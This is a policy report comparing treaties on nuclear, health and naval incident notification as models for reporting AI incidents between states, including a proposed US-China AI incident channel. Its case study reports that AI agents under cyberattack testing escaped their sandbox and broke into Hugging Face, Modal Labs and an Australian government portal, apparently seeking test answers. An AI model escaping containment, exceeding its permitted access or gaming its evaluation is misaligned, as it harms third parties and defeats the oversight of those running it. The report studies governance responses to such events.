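# Treaties on reporting dangerous incidents between countries, as models for AI

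## What a duty to notify is, and why AI incidents raise the question

In international law, a duty to notify is an obligation to tell another government or an international body about an event without being asked. States have accepted such duties for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. No treaty creates one for artificial intelligence, so when an AI system built in one country does damage in another, the government that learns of it first does not have to tell the other.

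An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction causes harm or directly threatens it. The definition covers failures inside a laboratory as well as failures of products on sale, whether or not anyone intended harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. One event can be both. For example, an AI program might copy a few files from an electricity company while holding the access it would need to cut the power. The copying does little harm, but the program could have caused a blackout. Near misses are the easiest events to hide because they leave few victims to complain.

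Most existing rules on AI incidents require developers to report to a regulator. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union had made such reports mandatory for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California's law followed in January 2026, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) lists New York and Illinois as next, at the start of 2027. A duty to notify between states would go further, requiring a government that knows of an incident to tell another that does not. It would still depend on the rules for companies, because a government can pass on only what it knows, and it will often have to learn about AI incidents from a company.

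### Three older agreements and seven parts

Proposals for AI usually draw on three agreements. One is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow in May 1972 after years of collisions and near-collisions between their warships and aircraft. It is mainly a code of conduct for commanders who meet at sea, but it also has some notice provisions, under which each side announces dangerous exercises in advance and the two navies exchange information about collisions and other incidents.

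States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (the Early Notification Convention) in September 1986, five months after the explosion at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. More than 120 states have joined it. A state where an accident happens must warn other countries if radioactive material may reach them. It can do so directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

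The International Health Regulations (2005), or Health Regulations, took effect in 2007 and bind nearly every country. They require governments to report to the World Health Organization (WHO) any event on their territory that may amount to an international health emergency.

These texts differ a good deal in purpose, but any arrangement for giving notice has to settle the same seven things.

| Part | What it settles | How an older agreement handles it |
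|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The condition that, once met, makes the duty apply | Early Notification Convention: a radioactive release that may cross a border and matter for another state's safety |
| Sender | Who must give the notice | Health Regulations: an office in each country that WHO can reach at any hour (a contact point) |
| Recipient | Who must get it | Early Notification Convention: the states at risk, and the IAEA |
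| Deadline | How soon, and from what moment the clock runs | Health Regulations: 24 hours after the government has assessed the event |
| Content | What the notice must contain | Early Notification Convention: time, place, likely cause, nature of the release, weather |
| Checking | Whether anyone may test the notice, or ask about an event that nobody reported | Health Regulations: WHO may ask a government to confirm or deny a report from another source |
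| Consequence of silence | What happens to a government that says nothing | None of the three sets a penalty |

The parts of a duty to notify involve trade-offs. If the deadline is short, such as a day, a government can report only a little. A low trigger brings in reports of near misses, but also many trivial notices that the recipient has to read. A silent government faces pressure from its neighbours' anger and from the chance that they will find out anyway.

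### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The tests used AI agents, programs that pursue a task through many steps with little human direction. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. They had inferred that the answers to their test might be there. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November, the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. About 700 agents took part, according to the complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*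 (2026).

The harm was real but fairly small. The agents reached internal data and credentials at Hugging Face, and the company later found that they had opened five customer datasets, according to Xinhua. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. A second company, Modal Labs, said that OpenAI's agent had gained access to its systems too, Fortune (2026) reported. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said that four accounts on four other services were also affected. The agents also compromised part of OpenAI's own research network, but OpenAI says that its customers' data was unaffected.

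Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself in the week of 13 July and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described what the intruder had reached, advised users to replace their access tokens (the keys that programs use in place of passwords) and said that the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Hugging Face knew that an AI system had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was.

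OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August. According to that account, an internal alert on 19 July set off an investigation, and the next day OpenAI's staff linked the company's own agents to the break-in. The company notified Hugging Face and disclosed its involvement to the public on 21 July. California's complaint alleges instead that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack, days later. No court has tested the complaint's allegations, and OpenAI has an interest in how the timeline is told. The outside investigation that OpenAI allowed does not settle the matter. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the company limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which ends six days before the alert.

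Several authorities heard about the incident by different routes. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government bodies, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A California law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of that office, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold". In July, the legal researchers Arnold and Llerena (2026) had written in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the question was arguable either way, but they doubted that the incident met every element of the definition of a critical safety incident.

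The European Union did get a report. On 31 July, Foo's Reuters article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quoted a European Commission official as saying that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which had just disclosed break-ins by its own models, had each informed the Commission before going public. If OpenAI's dates are right, the Commission can hardly have known more than a day or so before everyone else, since OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it on the 21st. It remains unclear whether EU law required the report. Fischer and Presta write that the EU's AI Office, the Commission department that receives such reports, judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The investigation seems not to have become a formal case by early December, when *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026)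 described the Commission as still weighing the companies' answers. Formal probes could open that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

Every notice in this account began with a company, and OpenAI largely chose what went into its public ones. A deadline for notification is hard to pin down because it depends on when OpenAI can be said to have known. By its own account, one of its teams noticed in late May that an agent had broken the rules by reaching the internet, and on 5 July its security staff opened an incident over the agents' activity on an internal system. The people handling the July incident did not grasp the significance of what had happened in May. A duty that covered near misses might therefore have produced a warning weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but only if someone had recognised the May event as a near miss. If the duty applied only once there was harm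 and a known cause, notice could have come no earlier than 20 July, more than a week after the break-in began.

No government is reported to have warned another about the incident. Hugging Face is a private company and could handle the breach itself, but the agents might have entered a foreign ministry instead. Something close to that did happen in Australia, where OpenAI took a month to tell the government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal and then, as Fischer and Presta recount, sent an email to a general public inbox. Even if US officials had known sooner, no treaty would have obliged them to tell the Australian government.

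### What another government could do with a warning

An early warning is useful only if the recipient can act on it. Recipients can respond to an incident of this kind in several ways, including by repairing the flaw that allowed it. The agents had escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a commercial software product. OpenAI reported the flaw to the vendor, which confirmed to Fortune that it had fixed it, but a fix protects only those who install it. A government that hears early can push its own ministries, hospitals and power companies to do so. Arnold and Llerena give this as a reason for passing incident information on to vulnerable companies, since many organisations may have the same weakness. There is a case for some secrecy at the start, because news of an unrepaired flaw is as useful to attackers as to defenders.

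A government can also use a notice to block traffic from an attack that is still going on. According to OpenAI, the agents had turned one outside account into a relay and used another to store data. If a notice names such accounts and addresses, other networks can refuse traffic from them.

Searching one's own systems may matter more, since an intruder found in one system has often entered others. In this case the list of affected parties grew for weeks after the first announcement. On 16 July, Hugging Face sensibly asked its users to review recent activity on their accounts, but the intruder had not been named. Once OpenAI had identified its own agents as the source, it could use its records to describe in detail how they behaved, which few victims could do alone.

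The remaining use of notification is diplomatic. For five days the public knew of a sophisticated attack by an unidentified party. Hamza Chaudhry leads work on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. KQED asked him how people would describe the same acts if a foreign state had committed them deliberately. "We would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage," he replied, and added that an indictment or sanctions would eventually follow. A government that finds a rival's AI agents inside its defence ministry's systems will probably assume that the rival sent them deliberately. The rival could prevent retaliation by calling promptly to say that a test has gone wrong, with enough detail for the other side to confirm it. But a government caught spying would make the same call, so a claim of accident is credible only if it comes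 early, preferably before the victim has noticed anything, or if someone can check it.

How fast this has to happen is debatable. Arnold and Llerena think that many events, including the Hugging Face breach, would benefit from relaxed timelines, so that engineers can deal with the problem before they write about it. They mainly have in mind reports that help regulators learn how a new technology fails, for which a full account within a month is more useful than a thin one within a day. But countries can't wait a month to block an attack or calm a rival. For urgent cases, Arnold and Llerena suggest a bare notice at once and a proper report after the event. This would serve both purposes, and it is roughly how the nuclear and health agreements work.

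There are four main views on what governments should build. Some people favour a direct channel between rivals, above all the United States and China, which agreed in September 2026 to set one up, so that each can tell the other about an accident before suspicion grows. Others want a treaty duty to warn every country that an incident may reach, as the Early Notification Convention requires for radioactive releases. A third group wants governments to report to an international body, modelled on WHO, that may check their reports and question them when they report nothing. The most cautious think it is too soon for binding duties, and that companies and governments should first get used to sharing incident reports voluntarily.

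## The case for a direct channel between rival powers

Advocates of a direct channel for AI incidents usually begin with the example of the US and Soviet navies. In the 1960s the two fleets followed each other across the oceans at close range. Their planes passed near one another, their ships bumped, and each side made threatening movements, according to a summary published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). In May 1967 the US destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Neither government wanted a war over a minor collision, but a captain who saw guns turn towards the ship had very little time to decide whether the other crew was bluffing.

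The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Between those dates, a Soviet bomber flew low past the US carrier *Essex* and crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. Delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. According to a U.S. Naval Institute essay, Herbert Okun, the deputy head of the US delegation, began to expect a deal when President Nixon announced a visit to Moscow for 1972, because "leaders want to sign agreements at summits". John Warner, the US Navy Secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who commanded the Soviet navy, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement during the summit.

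### What the two navies agreed to do

Most of the agreement regulates conduct. Warships must avoid collisions and keep out of the other side's formations. They may not stage mock attacks, launch objects towards the other side's ships or shine lights at the bridge, from which the crew steer. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them. Both fleets spied on each other constantly and neither meant to stop, so the agreement allows surveillance ships to operate at a safe distance. The navies did not set that distance in metres but left it to the judgement of the people on the bridge.

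Ships also have to signal what they intend to do. During the agreement's first year the two navies drew up a special code for this, so an American captain who spoke no Russian could warn a Soviet ship of a turn.

Under the provisions on notice, a navy that plans something hazardous to ships or aircraft, such as firing missiles on an exercise, must generally announce it three to five days ahead. The provisions also have the two navies exchange information after a collision or near-collision through their naval attachés, the officers each navy posts to its embassy in the other's capital. One navy can then complain to the other about a reckless pilot without the complaint becoming a public protest.

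Delegations meet once a year to review how the agreement is working. At the first meeting, they found that the ban on mock attacks left non-military ships unprotected, and in May 1973 the two sides signed a protocol in Washington that extended the ban to them. The rules on manoeuvring still did not cover submerged submarines, because a submarine that had to announce its position would lose most of its military value. Ships must, however, signal when submarines are exercising near other vessels.

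Exchanging information after a naval incident differs from a duty to notify because both sides already know about the incident. When two warships collide, both navies are there, so a report supplies only an explanation and perhaps an apology. When an AI agent built in one country enters a network in another, the victim may not know that anything has happened, let alone who is responsible. The naval agreement is therefore good evidence on whether rivals can calmly discuss an accident that both have seen, but much weaker evidence on whether one of them will disclose an incident that the other has missed.

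### Whether it worked

John Lehman, the US Navy Secretary under President Reagan, said in 1985 that incidents had become far rarer than they were before the agreement. In 1983 he had praised it as "a good example of functional navy-to-navy process", according to FAS. Lehman was enlarging the US fleet at the time and sending it closer to Soviet waters, and had no obvious reason to flatter Moscow. But his own service ran the process, and outsiders cannot easily check his claim about incidents because the two navies kept the details of their reviews private. Any count would also depend on which close passes captains chose to report.

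Lehman's remark, made in 1985, suggests that détente alone didn't cause the fall in incidents, however large it was. During détente in the early 1970s, the two governments signed arms treaties and the American war in Vietnam wound down, so better relations could have calmed the crews without any agreement. But by 1985 détente was long over, the Soviet army was fighting in Afghanistan and Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire. If the agreement had done nothing, the incidents should have returned when relations worsened.

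In a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?*, Wuhan University historian Yuan Zhang used US government records of the negotiation to argue that both governments cared more about reducing incidents in ways that suited their other strategic and tactical aims. On this view, the agreement "merely changed the form of confrontation" without easing the tension between them.

An episode from 1988 supports Zhang. Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones, the *Yorktown* and the *Caron*, in waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its own. The United States wanted to show that foreign warships could pass there without Soviet permission, and the Soviets bumped the ships to show that permission was required. Neither side had misread the other's intentions, so better signals would not have helped. The two governments settled the dispute in 1989 with a joint statement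 on the law of passage.

Still, Zhang's finding is compatible with Lehman's. The agreement never limited the number of ships or their weapons, and the navies kept shadowing each other, but it made the shadowing less likely to kill someone by accident. An AI channel could at best do the same. The two countries would still race to build stronger systems, but each would be less likely to mistake the other's accident for an attack.

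The annual meetings may be the more useful part of the record. According to USNI, US and Soviet delegations kept meeting in alternating capitals even in the early 1980s, when all other contacts between the two militaries had stopped. The notable interruption came in 1985, after a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot dead a US officer, Major Arthur Nicholson. US Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger postponed that year's review from May to November, when it went ahead.

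Peter Schoette, a US diplomat who attended two of the review meetings in the mid-1980s, heard a Soviet admiral admit that a Soviet pilot had broken the agreement and promise to punish the pilot. Schoette called this "an unheard of event in the history of arms control dialogues". The USNI essay attributes such candour largely to privacy. The US Navy kept a rubber stamp reading "For US-USSR Eyes Only" for papers it meant to bring to the reviews. Neither side briefed the press, so an admiral could concede a mistake without it being reported at home.

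### Why the same idea has worked less well with China

The United States has since tried to build something similar with China. In January 1998 the two defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up yearly talks on safety at sea. The two sides took turns hosting and kept the details private. The Americans avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because it recalled the Cold War. They also left out signals for ships to use with each other. A regional forum of navies later included such signals in a code for unplanned encounters, and 21 navies recommitted themselves to the code at Qingdao in April 2014. That November the US and Chinese defence ministers signed a memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air. It adopted the 1972 ban on mock attacks, and the two sides added rules for encounters between aircraft ten months later.

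On paper, the United States and China have nearly everything that the US-Soviet agreement contained. Dangerous encounters have continued anyway, and the maritime talks have stopped and started as political relations changed. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China responded by cancelling the maritime talks and other military meetings. The maritime talks did not resume until 2024.

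The telephone lines have a worse record. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recount that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered in 1999, after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and again in 2001, after a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. A second line connects the two defence ministries, but calls on it require 48 hours' notice. China left that line unused during Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan and again in 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States.

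Direct channels have at least one reported success. In 2020, US officials learned that the Chinese military seriously feared a surprise American attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, allegedly told his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead if one were coming. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, cites this as a reported use of the defence line, but warns that hotlines are generally hard to assess because governments classify most of what passes over them.

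USNI offers several explanations for the difference between the Soviet and Chinese cases. In the talks, the Americans want their crews to be safe in international waters, while China also wants foreign forces to stay out of waters near its coast, and the two disagree about which waters are international. Commanders are now likely to learn of a dangerous pass from a video on social media, and once it is public, no admiral will quietly admit to bad flying. Some of the danger may also be deliberate, and safety talks cannot do much about a pilot who is following orders. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead US forces in the Pacific, said of Chinese crews, "I believe they've been directed to be more aggressive."

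The essay's remedy is an agreement between the American and Chinese governments. Warner and Gorshkov signed for their governments in 1972, but the later accords with China bind only the two defence ministries, and the Chinese leadership has repeatedly ordered its ministry to break off contact. A government-level accord might be harder to drop, but it would not fully solve the problem, because the hotline that nobody answered in 1999 and 2001 already connected the two capitals at the highest level.

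Raul Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer, argued in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement: A Recipe for Disaster* that the United States should not seek a Chinese version of its 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union. He thought a navy-to-navy pact would give China's fleet the standing of an equal, as the 1972 agreement had done for the Soviet fleet, and might win it a larger share of the Chinese defence budget. It would also frame the relationship in Cold War terms and reward a government with a record of broken promises. In his view, the Soviets had at least shared the American interest in free movement at sea, whereas the Chinese and American readings of the law "cannot be reconciled". He added that most of the harassment came from coast guards, fishing trawlers and small cargo ships, which a pact between navies would not cover, and that international collision rules already existed.

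China now has more warships than any other country, which largely settles whether to grant its navy equal standing. American officials signed the 1972 agreement on naval incidents even though they did not trust the Soviet Union. An earlier version of the collision rules applied to the American and Soviet navies throughout the 1960s and did not stop the mock attacks. The 1972 agreement added a more specific code, a private route for complaints and a yearly meeting at which officials had to answer them.

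Pedrozo's points about law and unofficial vessels are harder to answer, and both have counterparts in AI. If Washington and Beijing cannot agree on which events count as incidents, their officials will argue about that instead of exchanging facts. And the actors in an AI incident will usually be private companies, which are not parties to a government channel, just as trawlers are not parties to a naval pact.

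### What Washington and Beijing have agreed about AI

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the proposal. A week later, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the system was meant for incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

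Both governments announced a deal at the end of that week, as President Xi Jinping finished a state visit to Washington. The Chinese version, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), covers AI in the seventh of its eight items. The two countries will hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI". They also "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". In a separate paragraph, the two militaries agree to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

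The White House used nearly the same sentences as the Chinese announcement, but replaced "AI" with "SI", short for "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese announcement uses "AI" throughout. The difference may never matter, but if officials ever write down what the channel is for, they will have to decide whether a failure in a fairly ordinary AI system counts as a super intelligence incident.

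The administration was careful to limit what it had agreed to. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. A two-party channel suits a government that wants warnings from its main rival but no international body above it. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

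In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted by ChinaTechNews (2026) in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. China's public summary had listed none of this agenda. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead.

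Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate better on AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent described a firmer result in a television interview the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Neither Xinhua's account nor the Reuters report of the interview, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions the incident channel. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that, as of 28 November, neither government had explained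 how even the military pledge would work.

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not said who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) had pointed out that it was also unclear what kinds of notice each side would give the other. The reports from Shenzhen fill none of these gaps, so the AI channel is so far mostly undefined compared with the naval agreement.

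| Part | Incidents at Sea Agreement | US–China AI channel, from public statements |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A planned action that endangers ships or aircraft; a collision or other incident between the two sides | "AI incidents", with no definition |
| Sender | The navy that plans the action or took part in the incident | One of the two governments; no office named |
| Recipient | Mariners in the area beforehand; the other navy's attaché afterwards | The other government; no office named |
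| Deadline | Three to five days ahead, as a rule; none after an incident | No figure; Bessent has spoken of prompt warnings |
| Content | Information on the planned danger or on the incident | Not stated |
| Checking | A yearly review where each navy can raise the other's conduct | Not stated |
| Consequence of silence | No penalty | Not stated |

The governments may have answers to some of the blanks but prefer to keep them private, as the navies did with their reviews. Staffing and telephone numbers can stay secret without much harm, but the companies that would have to supply the information need to know what would trigger a report. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries still lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice and a common understanding of how to respond. LaRoche worries that one side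 could misread a technical failure as an attack. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What advocates want the channel to do

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren propose the most developed plan, a standing dialogue that would do much more than provide a telephone line. Officials from the two countries would agree on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents, and regularly exchange information about risks, incidents and their own domestic rules. They would also work out procedures for notifying each other, and meet after an incident to review what had happened. Godek and Elmgren take the format from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, with a coordinating group above subgroups for technical officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists.

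The four functions depend on each other. Without shared definitions, an official who sees something odd cannot tell whether it requires a notice, and if there are no routine exchanges, that official has never spoken to the person who would receive it. The meeting after an incident serves the same purpose as the navies' yearly review, where officers could compare accounts and correct the rules, as they did with the 1973 protocol. The September agreement provides for a dialogue and a channel, which could cover all four functions, but the governments have publicly committed only to exchanging views and opening the channel.

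Elmgren and Koh's proposal, written after Trump visited Beijing earlier in 2026, focuses on the direct channel itself. They define an AI incident more narrowly than this report does, as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes gradual problems, such as a model whose performance slowly degrades, and clearly hostile acts that one side attributes to the other's government. Their examples of incidents are an autonomous system that malfunctions, criminals who steal a leading model and spread it across the world, and a compromised system that attacks critical infrastructure in several countries.

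Elmgren and Koh also suggest which agencies should run the channel. The US State Department would lead, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that tests models from the leading US developers before release. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. Each government would need both diplomats and engineers, because diplomats would struggle to judge whether a technical report was alarming and engineers would have no authority to speak for their governments. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because countries often cut military contacts first when relations worsen. Godek and Elmgren give the military a larger role, and would use the existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world.

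Ruhl, who manages a fund for reducing catastrophic risks, had made a simpler proposal in June 2024, based on two other Cold War agreements. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow, Washington and Moscow set up a direct link between their leaders. Until then the Soviet embassy in Washington had given its telegrams to a messenger, and the ambassador recalled hoping that he would not stop on the way. The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 committed the two sides to tell each other about nuclear weapons accidents and to give warning of certain missile launches.

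Ruhl wants AI equivalents of both. A hotline, or an explicit agreement to use the existing ones for AI, would carry urgent calls. An accompanying agreement could require each side to announce companies' major training runs for new AI models and the deployment of new military AI systems. In one of Ruhl's scenarios, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and US officers need to tell the Chinese military that whatever the drone does next is unintended. In another, China learns that an AI system in a third country has begun amassing money on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and the two powers have minutes to act together.

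The 1971 agreement is in one respect a better precedent for AI than the 1972 naval agreement, because it covered events inside one country's forces that the other side might not understand or even see, and it committed each government to tell the other about them. The naval agreement has received more attention, however. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory body, suggested modelling an agreement on incidents with autonomous weapons on it, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, developed the idea in more detail with money from Ruhl's fund. Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel, has also held up the naval agreement as a model for managing the rivalry.

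The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows what a direct channel would need. OpenAI says that on 20 July its staff linked its agents to the attack. If the agents had entered a Chinese ministry instead, a US official could have given China useful information that day, provided that OpenAI had called the US government at once. That information would have been technical, listing the accounts and addresses the agents were using. A president on a hotline could have added a personal assurance but little else.

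Elmgren and Koh's limits on scope would have caused two problems. First, a breach that exposed some internal data might not call for a large-scale response, so under their definition nobody would have had to treat it as an incident. Second, China would likely have suspected a deliberate attack. The proposal reserves the channel for technical facts and sends hostile acts elsewhere, but nobody can tell which kind of event it is in the first hours, when the channel would be most valuable. The channel would therefore have to accept notices about events whose cause is still disputed and leave the question of blame for later.

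### Why a narrow exchange might outlast hostility

Advocates of a direct channel know that past calls have gone unanswered, but they argue that dialogues fail when they become useful as bargaining chips, and that good design can make them less useful that way. Godek and Elmgren think Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going when the meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides get some practical or strategic value from it.

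It matters most that both governments value the channel. If only the Americans want it, China can demand something in return, such as looser chip controls, or close it to punish them. Elmgren and Koh argue that China will be less tempted to use the channel as leverage if both governments fear roughly the same accidents, and they see signs that both now do. Xi has repeatedly called for risk warning and emergency response systems, and has singled out loss of control over technology as a concern. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. In the United States, the limited release of Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cyberattack abilities, helped persuade the Trump administration to tighten its oversight of the strongest AI systems.

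A narrow scope helps because it gives officials less to disagree about. The naval talks dealt with how close a pilot may fly and left Afghanistan to others. For the same reason, Elmgren and Koh would make the AI channel voluntary, with no enforceable commitments, and exclude intelligence matters and wider arguments about AI policy. The serious drawback is that a voluntary channel creates no duty to notify, so a government could keep quiet about a dangerous failure without breaking any promise.

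Regular use of a channel is meant to make both sides more likely to answer in a crisis. If a line is used only in crises, answering it is a political act, and a government can easily show anger by ignoring the call. Answering means much less politically when two technical offices already exchange routine messages every week. The US State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, for example, has exchanged arms control notices with Moscow since the late 1980s. When Russia suspended its last big nuclear treaty with the United States in 2023, it stopped the notices due under that treaty but said it would keep announcing ballistic missile launches under an older, narrower agreement.

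The precedents support this case only in part. China cancelled the maritime talks on which Godek and Elmgren model their dialogue, and the talks took more than a year to resume. The Soviet review of 1985 ran six months late. A yearly review can tolerate such delays, because the officers just have more to discuss when they next meet. An alert about AI agents loose in a power company's network is worthless after six months, and perhaps after six days. Advocates have good evidence that professional exchanges recover from political crises, but much less that China will answer during one, when a warning about AI would matter most. Their best reply is to keep the alert line separate from the meetings, so that a government can cancel the meetings in protest and leave the line open.

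Talks between the US and China survived a mild test in November 2026. On the 16th, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres, but Trump and Xi still met three days later. In the interview where he praised their understanding on military AI, Bessent also complained of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, but said competition would not affect the agreement. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, is more cautious. He thinks that distrust could slow cooperation and that it might start with limited exchanges of technical information.

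Privacy will be harder to arrange than it was for the navies. The Soviet admiral could admit a fault because the only witnesses were two sets of officers. An AI incident usually involves a company with customers and shareholders, and often a victim who is free to publicize it. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach within about a day of discovering it. A government that wants to warn a rival privately may have only hours before the rival reads about the incident in the news.

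The channel would also serve only the United States and China. Elmgren and Koh defend this choice, arguing that the two countries lead in advanced AI and that fewer parties are easier to coordinate, though they would leave room for others to join later. But an AI incident can affect any country. When one of OpenAI's agents got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, a working channel between Washington and Beijing would not have informed the Australian government.

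## The case for a treaty duty to warn other countries

In 1986 fallout from Chernobyl reached most of Europe. Through a channel between two governments, the Soviet Union could have warned only one of the countries affected. The Early Notification Convention requires countries to warn every country at risk from a nuclear accident, whether it is a rival, an ally or neither.

### Chernobyl and the delay in telling other countries

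Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded during a test in the early hours of Saturday 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told no other country until Monday evening.

| Moscow time | Hours after the explosion | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April, 1:23 a.m. | 0 | The reactor explodes |
| 27 April, about 2 p.m. | 37 | Soviet authorities start to evacuate Pripyat, the town beside the plant |
| 28 April, about 9 a.m. | 56 | Staff at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power station, find unexplained contamination |
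| 28 April, 9 p.m. | 68 | Soviet television announces an accident |

A routine check at Forsmark, about 1,100 kilometres from Chernobyl, found radioactive material on a worker's shoes. The managers suspected a leak in their own plant and cleared the site of non-essential staff. But other Swedish stations were also detecting radioactive material, the mixture of substances pointed to a damaged reactor core, and the wind had been blowing from the south-east. When Swedish diplomats asked in Moscow, officials at first said they knew of no accident. In a television statement of a few sentences that evening, the Soviet authorities admitted that a reactor was damaged, but gave no figures for the release and no advice to anyone abroad. Soviet experts gave a full account only in late August, at an IAEA meeting in Vienna.

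The neighbours lost time to prepare. Radioactive iodine does much of its damage through fresh milk, and half of it decays within eight days, so precautions matter most in the first week. A government that hears early can keep dairy cows indoors, tell people not to drink rainwater and hand out iodine tablets, which protect the thyroid gland best if people take them shortly before exposure or within a few hours of it. Poland's own monitoring network picked up the fallout before the Soviet statement, and on 29 April, more than three days after the explosion, the authorities began giving out iodine, which eventually reached over ten million children. The silence probably did the most harm inside the Soviet Union, where many children went on drinking contaminated milk. It is much harder to estimate how much illness a prompt warning would have prevented abroad.

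### The guidelines that already existed

Voluntary rules for this situation already existed. The IAEA published its *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* in 1985, fifteen months before the Chernobyl explosion. Soviet experts helped write them, along with experts from 18 other countries. The guidelines recommended that neighbouring states name contact points available 24 hours a day, test the communication lines often, and agree on a language and a way to verify notices. An event would be reportable if radioactive material might cross a border and could affect safety on the other side.

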